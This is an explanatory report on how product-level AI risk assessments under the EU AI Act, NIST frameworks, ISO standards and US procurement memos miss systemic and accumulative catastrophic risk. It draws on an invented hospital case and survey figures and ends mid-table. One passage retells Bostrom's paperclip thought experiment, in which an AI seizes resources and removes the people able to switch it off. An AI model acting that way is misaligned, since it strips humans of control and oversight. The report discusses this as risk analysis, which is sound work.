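# Product-level AI risk assessments and catastrophic risk: why they rarely connect and whether they should

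## What is a product-level risk assessment, and what is a catastrophic risk?

In a product-level risk assessment, the seller, buyer or operator of an AI product examines that one product, or one use of it, to find what could go wrong and decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. A bank might do one before letting a chatbot answer customers, or a city agency before buying software that ranks benefit claims. Many templates exist for these assessments. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared sixteen that were in circulation in late 2022, nine of them from government agencies.

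A catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or lasting damage to a society. A product-level risk assessment examines a single product, so it can miss the combined effects of many products. Suppose a thousand firms each buy an AI product and assess it competently, and every product passes. Each firm has learned something about its own product, but what the thousand products do together remains unknown, because finding out was nobody's task.

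In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) writes that assessments of immediate risks rarely connect with analyses of AI's long-run effects on society, and that risks can build up unnoticed between the two. This is an observation that isn't backed by a count. It also doesn't imply that the firms did anything wrong, since it would be strange for a form to ask a school to estimate how its homework software affects civilization.

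### The model, the product, the use and the market

Software that ranks job applicants is often built on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks and that other firms use to build products. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and how the model did in tests, and it can retrain the model, restrict what it will do or keep it off the market. But the developer usually cannot see the hiring decisions employers make with the software.

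The provider is the organization that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, in this case the firm that turns the model into a hiring product. It chooses which data the model receives and what the recruiter sees on the screen, and it can switch to another model. It hears its customers' complaints but knows little about its competitors' products. The deployer is the organization that uses the system in its own work, in this case the employer. Only the employer knows which jobs the system screens applicants for and whether a person ever reads the rejected applications. It can limit how it uses the system or stop using it, but it cannot fix the model.

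Then there is the market, which consists of all the employers, all the hiring tools and the handful of models beneath them. If most of the tools run on the same two or three models, an applicant whom one tool rejects may meet the same rejection everywhere, and no single employer's records will show it. A regulator can, where the law allows, demand data from many firms at once or set a rule for all of them. It also tends to know less than anyone else about how a particular product behaves. (One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that sells its own chatbot is also a provider, and if its staff use the chatbot it is a deployer too.)

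These levels matter because a harm can arise at one and be invisible at another. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways AI can put a whole system at risk. Many organizations may adopt the same model, so that its faults appear in all of them. Several models may fail together because they learned from similar data. A model may feed a large platform that amplifies its output, or it may entrench an existing bias in an institution such as a police force. An assessor who looks at a single deployment might notice the bias in the police force but has no way to see that many other organizations use the same model.

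Responsibility is also harder to assign for a whole market than for a single product. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, divides responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). All three usually fall to the same one or two firms for a single product, but to different parties across a market. The regulator may have the obligation without the data, the developer may have the capability without any legal duty, and no one employer's decision to drop its hiring tool would change much.

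### How an assessment usually runs

The assessor first defines how the tool will be used, including which jobs it covers and that a recruiter will read the fifty highest-ranked applications. The assessor then lists the hazards, meaning the things that could cause harm. The tool might mark down women, leak personal data or invent qualifications. Fifteen of the sixteen templates that Xia and colleagues compared cover three components of risk: the hazard, exposure (who it could affect) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them).

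The assessor then scores each hazard for likelihood and severity, and those with the highest scores are treated. For example, the provider might remove a data field, the employer might add a human check, or the two might agree not to use the tool for some jobs. Some risk always remains, and in the last step somebody with authority decides that this residual risk is acceptable.

The scoring rests on one of several meanings of the word "risk". Kasirzadeh lists four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. Scoring uses the last:

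expected harm = probability × consequence

Kasirzadeh's illustration is a language model that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, where the average liability claim costs $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. (The sum assumes that every wrong answer ends in a claim, which is harsh on the model, but the method is clear.)

This expected cost is per consultation, so the total depends on how many consultations take place. A clinic that holds 1,000 such consultations a year faces an expected cost of $5 million and can decide whether that is tolerable. A thousand such clinics together face $5 billion, but no clinic's worksheet includes that total. The expected cost is also the same whether the errors are spread over the year or all happen on one morning after a faulty update, although the two cases would affect a health service very differently.

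AI developers go through much the same steps with their most capable models. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company starts from scenarios of harm, estimates probability and severity for most of its risk categories, adds safeguards, and holds the model back if the residual risk is too high. It also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For a hiring tool, one such condition would be that most other employers had started using it too.

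### Where the line for "catastrophic" falls

There is no agreed threshold for calling a risk catastrophic. The expert survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland used one threshold, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's own rules for severe risks from its models, uses another. OpenAI's document for regulators uses a third, which is much lower.

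| Source | Term | Deaths | Money | Further wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Or civilization-scale harm to things such as democratic norms |
| OpenAI, own rules | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people" | "Hundreds of billions of dollars" | None in the definition itself |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Systemic risk | More than 50 | $1 billion | From a single incident |

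*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. This is the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", and it leaves out grave injuries, but it allows a comparison with the survey. The two thresholds then match on money, but the survey's is a thousand times higher on deaths. An AI-assisted attack that killed 20,000 people would be well above OpenAI's threshold and, counting deaths alone, well below the survey's. The statement "we found no catastrophic risk" therefore tells readers little unless they know which threshold was used.

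These numbers are all judgment calls. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels of their scale may not match across types of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Kasirzadeh (2024) writes in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that developers have not rigorously justified their thresholds, and that a firm that wants to avoid strict rules has a reason to argue for a high one. The numbers may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it will revise its Preparedness Framework.

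Whether a definition of catastrophic risk covers the combined harm of many products depends more on its wording about causes than on the number of deaths it requires. A definition that requires a "single incident" excludes harm that results only from several incidents together. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, similarly covered only devastation that an AI model "directly caused". Kasirzadeh objected that several models, each below the catastrophic threshold, might together exceed it.

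### Systemic risk and accumulative risk

Systemic risk is risk to a whole system, such as a market or a public service, rather than to one of its parts. The idea comes from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others that lent to it. Hacker and colleagues draw four features from the older definitions: the harm is widespread, it can exceed the sum of the individual losses, it may be irreversible, and it spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

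Systemic and catastrophic risk overlap but are not the same. A day-long failure of a country's card payments would be systemic but would probably kill very few people. A terrorist who used a chatbot to help make a pathogen could cause a catastrophe even if no system had a prior weakness.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for risks tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold may miss a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure, while counting a huge model that few institutions rely on as a systemic risk. The objection is a good one because financial regulators learned to look at the connections between banks as well as at the banks, and a count of training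 operations doesn't measure connections.

Accumulative risk builds up through many small effects rather than a single decisive event. Writers on AI use the term at different scales. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies it to slow changes in a whole society, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) starts with how repeated conversations with an AI system affect an individual user over time, even when each answer is acceptable by itself. Its comparison with social media suggests what researchers should look for, but it is not evidence that chatbots have the same effects.

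Insurers use a nearly identical term, "accumulation risk", to mean something else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains it as the possibility that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at the same time. This is correlated failure, in which many deployments fail at once from a shared cause, and it can happen within hours. The paper rates the danger from AI as low or manageable for now, but expects it to grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model developers.

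### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh developed the accumulative idea for existential risk, the extreme end of catastrophic risk, which covers human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It seizes the world's resources and removes the people who might switch it off, because both steps help it make more paperclips.

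Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that a society depends on, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In this case, "no single AI application poses an immediate existential threat." Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but significant in total. Under the other hypothesis, the trouble starts with one superintelligence and spreads everywhere in a single accelerating run. Under the accumulative hypothesis, it starts with many AI systems that have local effects, spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and builds up slowly as problems feed one another.

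In one hypothetical scenario set in 2040, fake media have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

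The scenario has a weakness as an argument for Kasirzadeh's theory, which holds that a modest disturbance can bring down societies once they are fragile enough. The disturbance here is an attack on three continents' electricity, which could well cross most of the thresholds in the table by itself. The build-up explains why nobody recovers from the attack, but it does not show that small effects could have done the damage without the attack.

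Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is evidence that shocks travel fast, but the world recovered from it. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real and argues that it calls for monitoring to detect when societies approach a critical threshold, but doesn't say where such thresholds lie. The paper establishes a possible path but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

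Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, in which the build-up ends in very great harm but not necessarily in a collapse without recovery. Most of the risks that product-level assessments could plausibly miss are of this kind.

### Three routes from products to catastrophe

A single product can cause a catastrophe directly, for instance by giving an attacker the missing steps for a biological weapon. Many products can also cause one by failing together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. Even when each product works as intended, many small effects can build up until institutions that people depend on no longer function.

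The routes can combine, since a society that has depleted its reserves will suffer more when many products fail at once. Each route requires an assessor to know different things. If one product is the direct cause, whoever tests it can, at least in principle, find the evidence. For shared failures and slow build-up, much of the evidence is outside the product, in how many others have bought the same thing, what their products run on, and how much strain the surrounding institutions are already under.

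## What do risk frameworks and purchasing checklists ask, and where do they stop?

Assessors usually take their questions about harm from a law, a voluntary framework or a buyer's form, which also sets the point at which they may stop. How far an assessment reaches depends on what the assessor must examine, whose harm counts, how far ahead to look and what evidence is enough. The EU AI Act has the most legal force of the texts in wide use, so its exact wording matters most.

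### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act's main product duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must check before sale, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

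The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive, so an unlisted use is not high-risk by this route, however many people it affects. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, published for consultation in May 2026, but they explain in detail how the Commission reads the Act.

Classification depends on the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This gives providers a reason to understate what their products are for. The European Commission has anticipated this, and a provider that markets a general assistant for every kind of task cannot avoid the high-risk label with one line in its terms of service.

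A provider also cannot avoid the Act's requirements by splitting a product into modules that look harmless on their own. Where several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats the whole configuration as a single system, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together. The Act therefore takes some combined effects into account, but only within one configuration. If a thousand employers each run a copy of the same hiring tool, the rule does not treat those copies as a single system.

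Elsewhere, the Act assigns the question of scale to the Commission. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses to it, and under Article 7 it must consider how widely an AI system is used or likely to be used. This division of labor is sensible because the Commission can gather information from many firms and a single provider can't. But the review only determines which uses belong on the list and doesn't estimate the combined effects of the listed systems.

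### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk label. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human judgment;
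- it prepares material for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Otherwise the provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. It must write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, register the product in an EU database and hand over the reasoning if an authority requests it.

Under the draft guidelines, the provider does not also have to check whether the product is in fact dangerous. The European Commission writes that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk beyond the four conditions, and accepts that "certain risks might remain" in an exempted system. The conditions concern how much the system influences a decision, not how many decisions it influences, so the result is the same whether one office uses the product or every office in the country does.

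One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that summarizes medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The system is exempt as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. Suppose every benefits office in a country bought this summarizer, and it tended to leave out symptoms that doctors had described informally. Individual officials would catch some of the omissions, but only someone who compared the offices would see the pattern, and the exemption does not require anyone to make that comparison.

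But the exemption is narrower than it may sound. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the conditions strictly, and a tool that scores or ranks applications does more than a narrow procedural task. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration of exempted systems but did not abolish it. Regulators can therefore start from a list of exempted products, but the list does not include how many people use them.

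### What the provider must examine under Article 9

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and update this work with data collected after the sale. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

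Some of the AI Act's wording supports a wider inquiry than most providers will probably make. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A provider of hiring software could therefore study what happens when most applicants use chatbots to write their applications. Article 1 also lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the things the Act protects. Article 9 doesn't repeat that list, but a provider could reasonably treat some threats to democracy as threats to fundamental rights, such as the right to vote.

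Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated through the development or design" of the system, or through adequate technical information. It would be unfair to make a provider answer for things it cannot change, but the limit determines which risks count at all, as well as what the provider must do about them. If the provider notices a serious risk that it cannot reduce, Article 9 does not require it to write the risk down or pass it to someone who could act. A different rule could have limited the duty to fix risks in this way and still required the provider to report any it noticed.

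The hiring tool's provider can reduce the tool's bias against women and prepare for a failure of the underlying model, for instance by arranging a backup from another developer, so both risks count under Article 9. But no change to the tool's design will alter the fact that most employers in the region use tools built on the same model. On a generous reading, part of the risk from this shared dependence still counts, because the provider could tell customers which model its tool runs on, and customers could use that technical information to avoid all depending on one developer. Article 9 allows this reading but does not prompt it.

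Under Article 9(5), the inquiry ends once the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who judges, though in practice it will be the provider. The word "overall" requires the provider to consider its system's hazards together. It doesn't clearly require adding up the harm across every customer, and it certainly doesn't cover competitors' products.

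### What the deployer must examine under Article 27

*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires some deployers of high-risk systems from the Annex III list to do their own assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy the system. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks that use AI to score people's credit, and insurers that use it to price life and health cover.

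The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It also lists the groups of people the use is likely to affect, the specific harms they could suffer, the human oversight it has arranged, and what it will do if something goes wrong. The assessment covers people well beyond the deployer's own staff and customers, but it is still limited to one organization's use, and the article doesn't require new tests or data from anyone else.

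Article 27 does not require an assessment for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. For catastrophic risk, this is a strange exception, because a failure there could hurt many people at once. The provider's Article 9 duties still apply and other laws govern infrastructure operators, which narrows the gap. But the operator, who knows what depends on the infrastructure, does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment.

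Deployers must send the results to a national supervisory authority. With hundreds of these assessments, an authority could compare them and notice, for example, that every benefits office in the country had bought the same product, but the article doesn't require it to compare them. The article also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. This saves effort, but anything the earlier assessor missed will be missing from every later assessment that reuses it.

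The 2026 amendments kept the fundamental rights assessment, but they let deployers cite or copy relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment, a separate document that EU privacy law requires. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, worries that deployers will use this as a shortcut and consider only privacy. The amended wording gives some protection, because deployers may reuse material only for obligations that the data protection assessment already meets. No deployer has to do the fundamental rights assessment yet, so it is unknown how they will behave.

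### When the EU duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the same amended timetable, the duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because of missing technical standards, which are supposed to tell providers in detail how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its author keeps up to date, only the standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

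Products already on the market receive a grace period. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. This grace period ends if the provider significantly changes the design, but not if sales grow. A hiring tool could therefore spread from one employer to ten thousand, and its cumulative effects could grow, without triggering any of the duties above. For systems intended for public authorities, the European Commission says providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

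### NIST's frameworks

The best-known American text is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and open to any organization. Its language is much broader than Article 9's. It covers harm to individuals, organizations, communities, society and the planet, and treats risks as potentially short-term or long-term, localized or systemic. Its examples of harm include damage to the global financial system and to supply chains.

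The framework also advises developers and deployers to stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This advice is stronger than anything in Article 9, but the framework does not define "catastrophic" or provide a method for finding out whether such risks are present, so the advice will not lead an organization to stop if it never looks for them.

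The framework divides the practical work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Governing applies to the whole organization, while the other three can be done for one AI system at a time. Each organization sets its own risk tolerance, so it also decides how far to look for risks. An organization that examines the whole market for its product and one that only tests its chatbot for rude answers could both say that they followed the framework.

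NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Misinformation and climate change are society-wide problems, and any one product contributes very little to them, so the revised text may give assessors fewer reasons to look beyond the product. The plan does not call for removing the parts about systemic and long-term risk.

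NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) is a companion document that adapts the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) to AI that produces text, images and other content. It distinguishes risks in the model or system, risks in a specific use, and risks at the "ecosystem level", beyond a single system or organization. Its main example of an ecosystem-level risk is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations rely on the same model. NIST explains in a footnote that this can make correlated failures more likely in settings such as hiring and lending. The profile also mentions effects on labor markets and the slow damage that disinformation may do to trust in public institutions.

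So the profile identifies the problem that a product-level assessment tends to miss, but it offers users less guidance on what to do about it. NIST's working group concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents, and the suggested actions mostly cover those topics. NIST adds, correctly, that the remedies for ecosystem-level risks may differ from those for faults in a model, but it leaves a hospital or a bank to work out how they differ.

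The profile also covers only risks that already had empirical evidence in July 2024, excluding "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. This is reasonable in a guide for ordinary organizations, because a town council can't do much with a forecast about superintelligence. But it can exclude harms that build up slowly, since strong evidence may arrive only after the harm is well advanced. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. On chemical and biological weapons, NIST relied on studies that found chatbots gave little help beyond an ordinary web search. Those studies tested the models of their day, so in late 2026 they provide very little information about current ones.

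The profile's main list has twelve risks, and another footnote suggests a way to group them. It places only three under "ecosystem / societal risks (or systemic risks)": data privacy, environmental impact and intellectual property. It puts "harmful bias and homogenization" under technical faults and "information integrity", which includes large disinformation campaigns, under misuse. Labor markets do not appear in the grouping, although NIST used them as an example of ecosystem-level risk one page earlier. NIST presents this as only one possible grouping and warns that some risks belong in several categories. Still, an assessor who used the three risks grouped as systemic as a checklist would not be prompted to consider shared dependence on one model.

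### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC, publish three relevant voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI, and auditors can certify organizations against it. It addresses society more directly than Article 9 does, because one of its listed controls has the organization assess and document the potential societal impacts of its AI systems throughout their life cycle. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society at large.

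ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 standard for managing AI risk, builds on ISO's general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organization doing the assessment. They may well include the public good, but the definition less easily covers harm to strangers that never leads to a lawsuit or scandal for the organization.

A firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 will usually have some documentation of its AI systems' effects on society, though it may omit a listed control if it justifies the omission. That is more than many assessors can show, but the documentation covers only the firm's own systems. If 50 firms each sell a hiring tool with 2% of the market, each can truthfully write that its effect on the labor market is small, even though together they cover every employer.

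### What buyers ask

Buyers can ask sellers questions that no regulator has asked, and the US government buys enough to expect answers. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI in April 2025. Memo M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For those uses, the agency must test the system, assess its likely impact on matters such as privacy and civil rights, monitor it once it is running, and have an official accept the remaining risk. Each assessment again covers a single use by a single agency.

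Memo M-25-22, which governs purchasing, directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, to settle who owns the data, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The requirement on dependence comes closest to addressing the whole market, and the memo is meant to promote competition among American AI suppliers. But an agency can meet that requirement with a contract that makes switching easy, even if every other agency has signed the same contract with the same vendor. In December 2025 the same office added memo M-26-04, which covers two more qualities of the product, the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models.

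The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that began in San José, California, publishes a template for state and local governments called the AI FactSheet, which vendors complete. The vendor describes the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, biases and the conditions under which it works poorly. A buyer learns a lot from honest answers, and the section on bias also covers residents who never chose the product, but every section is about the one system on offer. US universities often use a longer questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, whose recent versions include questions about AI. It grew out of information security and is mainly meant to establish whether a supplier will protect the university and the people whose data it holds.

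Forms also matter only when somebody uses them. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. Some AI tools reached city departments without a formal competition, for instance because the price was below the threshold for one. These purchases can miss the review at which a city would normally present its questionnaire. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is across the country, but they suggest that small, cheap products, which are the most likely to spread widely, may also be the ones buyers examine least.

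The texts differ more in whose harm they count than in what the assessor examines:

| Text | What the assessor examines | Whose harm counts | Period | Evidence | What ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | One system's intended purpose | People subject to the decisions it supports | Before sale | The provider's written reasoning | The system meets one of four conditions |
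| AI Act, Article 9 | One high-risk system | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk | The system's life cycle | Tests and data from use | The provider cannot reasonably reduce the risk, or accepts what remains |
| AI Act, Article 27 | One deployer's use | Groups the use is likely to affect | The planned period of use | A written description | The deployer completes the headings and notifies the authority |
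| NIST, Generative AI Profile | A model, a use or the "ecosystem" | Anyone, up to society as a whole | Sudden or gradual | Evidence that existed in July 2024 | The risk is speculative, or within the user's own tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's own AI systems | Individuals, groups and societies | The system's life cycle | A documented assessment | The organization accepts the risk or justifies omitting the control |
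| Memo M-25-21 | One high-impact use | People whose rights or safety it affects | Before and during use | Tests and an impact assessment | An official accepts the risk |

An organization that follows NIST or ISO closely will at least come across the word "society". But neither provides figures from outside the organization, so it can only guess what other organizations are doing.

### A hospital group buys an assistant

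The following case is invented. In 2028, a group of six public hospitals in an EU country buys an AI assistant that answers patients' messages, offers them appointments and drafts their letters for a clerk to approve. A small software firm built the assistant on another firm's general-purpose model and first sold it in 2028, so the grace period doesn't apply. The assistant is not a medical device.

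In its simplest form, the assistant offers whichever appointments are free. It doesn't decide who may receive care or who goes first, so none of the uses in Annex III seems to fit. If none does, the Act's high-risk provisions don't require anyone to describe the product's hazards. The software firm doesn't have to prepare an Article 9 file, and the hospitals don't have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. The firm also doesn't have to record why its product is exempt, because that duty covers only products with a listed purpose. Data protection law still applies, and separate EU rules cover the developer of the model.

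Now suppose the firm adds a feature that reads patients' messages and moves urgent cases up the waiting list. The draft guidelines treat a system that prioritizes home-care hours as high-risk because it influences who gets essential care, and the new feature does much the same. The feature also evaluates each patient's health, which is a form of profiling, so the firm can't use the exemption. Osborne Clarke reads the draft to mean that one module with a listed purpose makes the entire system high-risk. On that reading, Article 9 also covers the bookings and letters.

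The firm's file would now list several risks. The assistant might miss a description of chest pain because the patient used slang, or tell a patient with diabetes to fast before a scan without mentioning insulin. It might work less well for people who write in a second language. The firm tests for each problem, adds a rule that sends patients with certain symptoms straight to a nurse, and judges the remaining risk acceptable. The hospitals' own assessment records which groups of patients the assistant affects, how often the hospitals will use it and how a patient can complain.

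An outage of the underlying model belongs in the file too, because the firm can prepare for it with a plain booking form that works without AI. The firm might rate the severity low because bookings would slow for up to four hours, staff would answer the telephones, and urgent patients would go to the neighboring hospital group. That rating depends on the neighbors having capacity to help, and if their assistant runs on the same model, they will be short of staff at the same time. The firm does not control which assistant the neighbors buy, and Article 9(3) does not require it to find out.

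The hospital group's risk officer also works through the Generative AI Profile and adds several useful entries. NIST warns that a false summary of a patient's information could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Under "human-AI configuration", the officer notes that busy clerks may approve letters without reading them. Under "value chain", the officer asks whether the software firm has checked its model supplier properly.

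The profile also allows an entry on algorithmic monoculture, and a determined officer would write one. But the officer would need to know which models the assistants in other hospitals use, and the profile doesn't explain where a hospital could get that information, so the entry would probably say only that the risk exists.

| Matter | Under Article 9 or 27 | Under NIST's profile |
|---|---|---|
| A letter contains dangerous instructions | Recorded | Recorded |
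| The model fails and the group's bookings slow down | Recorded | Recorded as a supplier risk |
| Other hospitals lose their bookings at the same time | No duty to ask | Permitted, but the officer lacks the data |
| Hospitals across the country lose the staff who could run bookings by hand | No duty to ask | Permitted, but the officer lacks the data |

The software firm could supply part of the missing information by listing the other hospitals that have bought its assistant. But it doesn't know which hospitals have bought a competitor's assistant built on the same model. The model's developer knows which software firms are its customers, but not necessarily which hospitals those firms serve.

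## How often are large-scale risks left out, and why?

Companies are free to assess more risks than the EU AI Act or NIST's frameworks require. It is hard to tell how often they do, because they rarely publish their product-level assessments and nobody appears to have counted which risks those assessments cover. The best available substitute is companies' public statements about AI risk.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

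For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected 539 documents from 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by stock-market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The documents included every company's annual report and others that discussed AI risks or the company's AI governance. A language model matched passages to a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. A company received credit for a risk if it recognized anywhere that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

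Even by that low standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged, at 41%, and 26% of companies acknowledged loss of privacy. Only 4% acknowledged loss of human agency (people handing key decisions to AI until they have little control left). One company acknowledged multi-agent risks, such as failures that cascade through interacting AI agents. None acknowledged power centralization (the concentration of power and resources in whoever controls advanced AI) or competitive dynamics (developers or countries racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety).

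The researchers also compared these results with expert ratings of each risk's severity. The rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a weak positive one, but not with a strong tendency to mention the worst risks most often.

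AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks are an exception, since experts rated them among the most severe risks and 35% of the largest companies acknowledged them. But this category ranges from malware to biological weapons, so a bank that acknowledges the risk of AI-written malware counts the same as a company that acknowledges the risk of an engineered pandemic.

Saeri and colleagues measured public statements, not internal assessments. A company may study a risk carefully without publishing anything, or mention it in one sentence without acting on it. The researchers emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 responded. A supermarket chain may also have no reason to write about power centralization, but the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models do, and none of them mentioned it either.

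The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew it. Both have published rules for handling catastrophic risks, so the figures probably understate how often the leading developers acknowledge such risks.

### How severe experts think the missing risks are

The severity ratings come from a survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri and colleagues, which defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, including 18% for power centralization and about 17% for competitive dynamics. Even assuming practical and affordable safeguards, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

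There are good reasons to discount these figures. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty, and as few as 34 people rated some risks. The researchers chose the experts for their knowledge of AI, not their forecasting record. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, although at least one tournament used a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths. The survey's financial threshold is also easier to reach than its threshold for deaths. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused more damage than that in a single year.

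The ranking is even less reliable, because the five highest severity scores are nearly tied, from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The exact correlation with company statements therefore deserves little weight. The evidence is stronger that the largest companies almost never mention several risks that a large group of specialists takes seriously.

### What US federal documents cover

Companies might leave these subjects to governments. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026 for the same 24 risks. An AI model recorded whether each document ignored a risk, mentioned it briefly or described specific measures against it.

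| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 87 | 37 |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 184 | 48 |
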